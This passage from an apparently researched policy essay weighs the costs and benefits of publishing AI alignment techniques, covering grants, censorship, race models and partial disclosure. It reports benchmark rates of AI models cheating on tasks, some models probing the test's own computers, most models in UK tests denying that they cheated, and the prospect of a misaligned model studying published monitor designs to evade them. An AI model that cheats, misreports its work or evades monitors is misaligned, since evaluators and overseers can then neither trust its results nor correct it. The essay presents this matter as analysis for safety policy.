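| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cost is one possible explanation, since training against cheating takes staff and computing power. But a few sentences of instruction can reduce cheating at almost no cost. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of cases without a warning and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings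 than without one. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers. A developer that wants reliable behaviour therefore probably has to pay for training as well.

Know-how could explain why some companies do better than others, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences between models from the same company. Google's engineers produced both Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. But Google may have learned how to reduce cheating in the time between the two models, as Anthropic may have between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

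**Priorities** may matter too. Google sells its Flash models on speed and low price, and may have spent less effort on how they behave. The company behind Grok received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which fits Grok's poor result here. But a company that cared as much as its competitors and knew less could have got the same result.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also owe their low rates to methods they have not published, which would be less comfortable for supporters of open publication. The gap would then be evidence that secrecy harms everyone else, rather than that developers ignore free techniques. The figures do not show which techniques each developer used, so they can't settle this. Funders could learn more by asking developers which published methods they have tried, what each cost, and why they dropped any of them.

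The range of uncertainty for Opus 5.5's score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. An average also doesn't show the pattern of cheating. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios, or about once in 12 tries in all of them, and these faults would need different remedies. A low score also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read.

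The UK's AI Security Institute measures cheating differently, counting any action that breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the limits set for the task. It uses an AI monitor to check each record for such actions, but the monitor can miss cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds. All five frontier models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Rates from the two organisations are not comparable, but both found that cheating remains common despite years of published research on it.

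Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse with credit, but keeps the test scenarios private so they do not end up in training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests to check the scores.

### Grants for open research

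Frontier developers pay for much of the open research themselves, while universities and nonprofits depend more on grants. Resolution's $160 million, from July 2026, adds considerably to what the British government and other funders already provide.

Companies offer smaller amounts. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining and ways to remove dangerous material from training data without losing too much useful science. A developer of open-weight models has its own reasons to want both. The credits pay only for computing on Tinker, so a researcher without a salary would still need another funder.

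Grants suit open publication because the researcher has already been paid and loses no income by giving the result away. A funder can also pay for work that earns little academic credit, such as maintaining a test, writing clear instructions or helping a small developer use a new method.

It is harder to know how much extra research a grant produces. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed one. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They think the effect was small because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

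Alignment researchers have fewer funders to apply to, since Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money from major donors. A grant is therefore more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, but a funder's mistakes also do more damage. If a funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects, a researcher with a good project and nowhere else to apply has a 40% chance of getting no funding. With three such funders making their mistakes independently, the chance falls to 6.4%. It would fall much less if the funders relied on the same few advisers.

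Funders also have to choose projects before they see any results. In 2017, a panel looking for ways to make chatbots safer could easily have rejected a proposal to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers who know that panels prefer predictable projects may propose those instead of riskier ideas. Funders can reduce the problem by giving many small grants first, then larger ones to the projects that go well, or by adding a prize for results. They can also fund a good researcher for several years without specifying the project.

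### Should governments publish their alignment methods?

Governments may develop alignment techniques for their own military or intelligence systems, and they tend to be very secretive. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that they publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, but keep secret what makes their systems more capable. If the United States found a better way to detect deception by AI and kept it secret, a rival's systems would be no safer, and an accident involving one could harm Americans too.

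Suppose the United States has a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system and a rival has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 6%. If the United States publishes its alignment method and this lowers the rival's risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 2%. The United States gets most of the benefit of its discovery only if the rival uses it.

The proposal acknowledges that some techniques, including RLHF, also improve capabilities. It suggests leaving out sensitive details where possible and accepting a small drawback where it isn't. It also predicts that intelligence agencies will resist, so legislatures would have to make publication compulsory and an independent body would have to decide what counts as alignment. International inspectors, modelled on those for nuclear energy, would check that countries complied.

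The proposal's claim that publication has no strategic downside for a country is less convincing. A rival's army might hold back an AI system that sometimes ignores orders. A published method that fixed this would make the system safer, but also ready for use. If the rival then deployed more systems, or deployed them sooner, some of the reduction in risk would disappear.

Inspectors would also find it much harder to verify how a country trained a secret model than to count missiles. Governments could start by sharing tests and monitoring tools, which generally reveal less about how to build a capable system. Rivals could run these privately on their own models without admitting that they had a problem.

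## When can publishing an alignment technique do harm?

Besides making a rival's military AI ready for use, publishing an alignment technique can help developers build more capable models, governments censor their citizens and attackers get around a safeguard. These risks vary by technique, and some would remain even if the inventor kept the technique secret.

### Techniques that also make models more capable

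RLHF began as safety research and became part of OpenAI's very successful ChatGPT. Guest and colleagues describe how such work can speed up the development of more capable systems. A more useful model helps AI researchers with their work and earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one. Its success also attracts competitors. After ChatGPT's release, Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products.

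Research that was never meant to improve a product can have the same effect. Engineers who found a way for models to handle longer texts wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability research.

Publishing an alignment technique can do harm if it speeds up capabilities more than safeguards. Suppose developers will build a dangerously capable system in 36 months, but adequate safeguards will take 40. If a paper brings the system forward by three months and the safeguards by two, the system will exist without adequate safeguards for five months instead of four. If the paper instead brings the system forward by one month and the safeguards by six, the safeguards will be ready a month before the system.

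Nobody can measure these effects precisely, and RLHF shows why even experts disagree about them, since it made GPT-4 first more willing to help with a crime and then less. OpenAI initially used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical found that this early version suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. OpenAI then used more RLHF to make the model less harmful before releasing it.

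Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental contributions to capabilities matter much, because so many people already work on capabilities deliberately. Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, since a developer that keeps a useful technique to itself still sells a better product and can spend the income on a more capable model. Concern about these contributions is therefore more useful for deciding which research to fund than what to publish. A public funder can favour work that reduces risk without doing much to improve products, such as model organisms.

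### Methods that help a censor

Alignment techniques make a model do what its developer intends, even if the developer intends to mislead people. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that governments and companies already use these techniques for censorship and manipulation.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Other developers use the same kind of data to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb.

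A company's owner can do something similar. When Elon Musk disagreed with answers from Grok, his company's model, he announced that he would "fix" them. The model's tone soon changed, apparently because the company had edited its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Some of these changes led Grok to praise Hitler.

Editing a system prompt costs almost nothing and requires little expertise, so withholding alignment papers would not have prevented this. Governments can also block foreign models, as China has done. But more advanced techniques could give censors a new ability to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts users write to get around a model's restrictions. A technique that made jailbreaks impossible would keep terrorists from getting answers about weapons, but it would also keep dissidents from getting answers about a massacre their government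 censors.

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also do serious harm. They want developers to disclose more about their alignment methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and to see better tests for political bias and suppressed information. Publication helps with such tests, since outsiders can look for censorship more easily if they know how developers carry it out. They also want users to be able to choose between models from competing companies.

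Guest and colleagues would instead keep powerful AI systems away from malicious actors, for example by controlling access to large computing clusters and protecting models from theft. Neither measure would do much to stop a government that can direct its own AI companies. But such a government could also pay researchers to develop censorship methods, so keeping alignment techniques secret elsewhere would probably only delay it.

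### Safeguards that attackers can study

Computer security experts have long argued about whether to publish the details of a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing the system takes far longer. A safeguard that works only while its design is secret will fail once an employee leaks it or an attacker works it out.

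A developer can keep an alignment technique's test questions and exact monitor settings private and change them often, like the key to a cipher. The general method is more like the cipher itself, and other developers need to know it to use the technique.

When security researchers find a flaw in a product, they commonly tell its maker privately and publish later, often after about 90 days. This limited delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. AI developers could handle flaws in safeguards similarly, but some of these flaws may still have no known fix after 90 days. Developers of open-weight models also can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

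The attacker may also be the AI model itself. Models learn from text on the internet, which includes papers about how developers monitor them. A misaligned model that knew how a monitor worked might evade it more easily. Developers can remove such papers from their training data, but an AI agent with web access could still look them up.

The main benefit of publishing is that more people look for mistakes. If a developer's staff have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, and four outside teams each independently have the same chance, the chance that someone notices it rises to 92%. Bostrom (2017) adds in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may therefore be particularly useful in safety work.

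Bostrom also points out that openness can do harm even without attackers, because systems built on the same code and methods may all share the same flaw. A developer can reduce this danger by using a published safeguard alongside one of its own.

### Why safer systems can lead to more risk

Publishing an alignment technique can do harm when the technique makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the public. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley".

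Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a model, and the public would gain another $10 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion and society as a whole $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the developer's expected loss is $12 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it doesn't release the model. A new technique then lowers the chance to 10%. The developer's expected loss falls to $2 billion and it releases the model, although society's expected loss is $100 billion and its gain only $20 billion. The release benefits society only if the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe below 2%.

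A regulator could prevent this by blocking releases that are too risky for the public. If there is no regulator, the effect of a technique depends partly on what developers would have done without it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models how safety discoveries affect the risks that two competing states take. Each state can wait, use a cautious version of a technology, or use a more powerful and dangerous version. Suppose the cautious version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one 10%. A state that is only mildly hostile to its rival chooses the cautious version. If a safety discovery halves both risks, that state may switch to the powerful version, which raises the risk from 1% to 5%. A very hostile state would have used the powerful version anyway, so the same discovery lowers its risk from 10% to 5%. Safety discoveries are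 therefore more likely to reduce risk when rivals are already choosing the more dangerous option.

**An all-out race.** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that somebody will build the AI whatever the danger. Each of $n$ teams has a level of skill between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins the race. Its safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. The teams' hostility, $e$, runs from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster. When nobody knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster is

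$$1-\frac{\mu}{e\times n}$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least as large as $e\times n$. With two fully hostile teams and $\mu=1$, the chance is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

A safety technique that reduces performance less would help in this race. If it halved the points a team gives up for safety, skill would matter twice as much by comparison, as if $\mu$ had risen from 1 to 2. Both teams would then choose full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. The paper does not work through this case, but the result follows from its formula. No team in this model can decide to wait, so a safety technique can't lead a cautious team to join the race.

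Sharing other information can instead increase the risk. If the two teams learn how skilled they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, so secrecy about progress isn't always safer. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and make teams less hostile.

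Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He is more worried about openness about algorithms and code, because it could bring competitors closer together. If a leading developer needed six more months to make its system safe, a competitor just behind could overtake it in that time. Openness about what systems can do helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

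Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more favourable to sharing capability findings. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

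The developers go so fast because delay is much less attractive to each of them than to the group. Together, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced a measure of total danger by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A single racing developer would want a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because it bears only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because it could lose the market by delaying.

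If all three developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would speed up all three equally. In practice, companies publish later and less completely, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Even a short delay gives the inventor a lead, so this kind of openness may be closer to the tight race that Bostrom fears.

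Gan's result on openness covers only capability findings, with safety effort fixed at 5% of computing power, so it doesn't settle whether developers should share safety findings. Other calculations in the paper are more relevant to that question because they vary how much safety research developers do or how productive it is.

| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
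|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Developers must use 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | 54% |
| Developers follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

If safety research became 25% more productive and developers didn't change their speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Because developers speed up, it falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the benefit is lost. In Gan's other cases with more productive safety research, the loss is up to about a third. This suggests that if publishing safety findings makes safety research more productive, it would still reduce risk, though by less than if developers didn't speed up.

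These figures illustrate how a race might work and aren't predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed several other inputs. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

**Sharing in exchange for restraint.** A leading country might also use its discoveries to persuade a rival not to race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the country behind gives up one kind of technology. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because its rival could otherwise start racing again. A promise of regular cash payments is less credible, since the leader could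 stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

A country that leads in AI could publish its alignment techniques and keep other discoveries that its rival wants to bargain with. If it published everything, it would have nothing left to offer, but alignment techniques are a poor thing to hold back because the leader is also safer if its rival uses them.

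### Releasing a technique later, or only in part

As an alternative to immediate publication or secrecy, a developer could delay a paper until it and other developers have installed the safeguard that the paper describes. As in computer security, it should set the publication date in advance so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

Bostrom considers a longer-term version, in which a developer publishes freely while dangerous AI is still far off and becomes more secretive as it gets closer. Early openness has little downside, because the information would probably have spread anyway by the time dangerous AI was close. But competitors would know that the openness was temporary, so they could not count on sharing the benefits of the most advanced systems and would have less reason to slow down.

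Another option is to share a technique only with vetted developers. Guest and colleagues suggest considering this for findings that could also speed up dangerous capabilities, perhaps with a national AI safety institute as intermediary. They acknowledge that this conflicts with scientific norms of openness and makes the work harder to check and improve, so it will often be the wrong choice. Competition law may also complicate a private exchange between rivals. Vetting could also exclude the developer that most needs the technique, so it would be better to ask whether a developer can keep the details secure and will use them for safety than to require a good safety record.

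A company can also publish its results without its methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of such withholding, though it concerns evidence about the pace of AI research and not an alignment technique. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that competitors could use the details to speed up their own progress.

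METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge for themselves which is right.

Even so, the arrangement allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

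Publishing results while withholding details works better for a risk assessment than for an alignment technique. Readers can use a conclusion about risk without seeing all the evidence, but a developer can't train a model with a technique it knows only by its results. Announcing those results could still encourage others to look for a similar method, because they would know one exists. It could also make a company look safer than it is, unless an independent tester has confirmed that the technique works.
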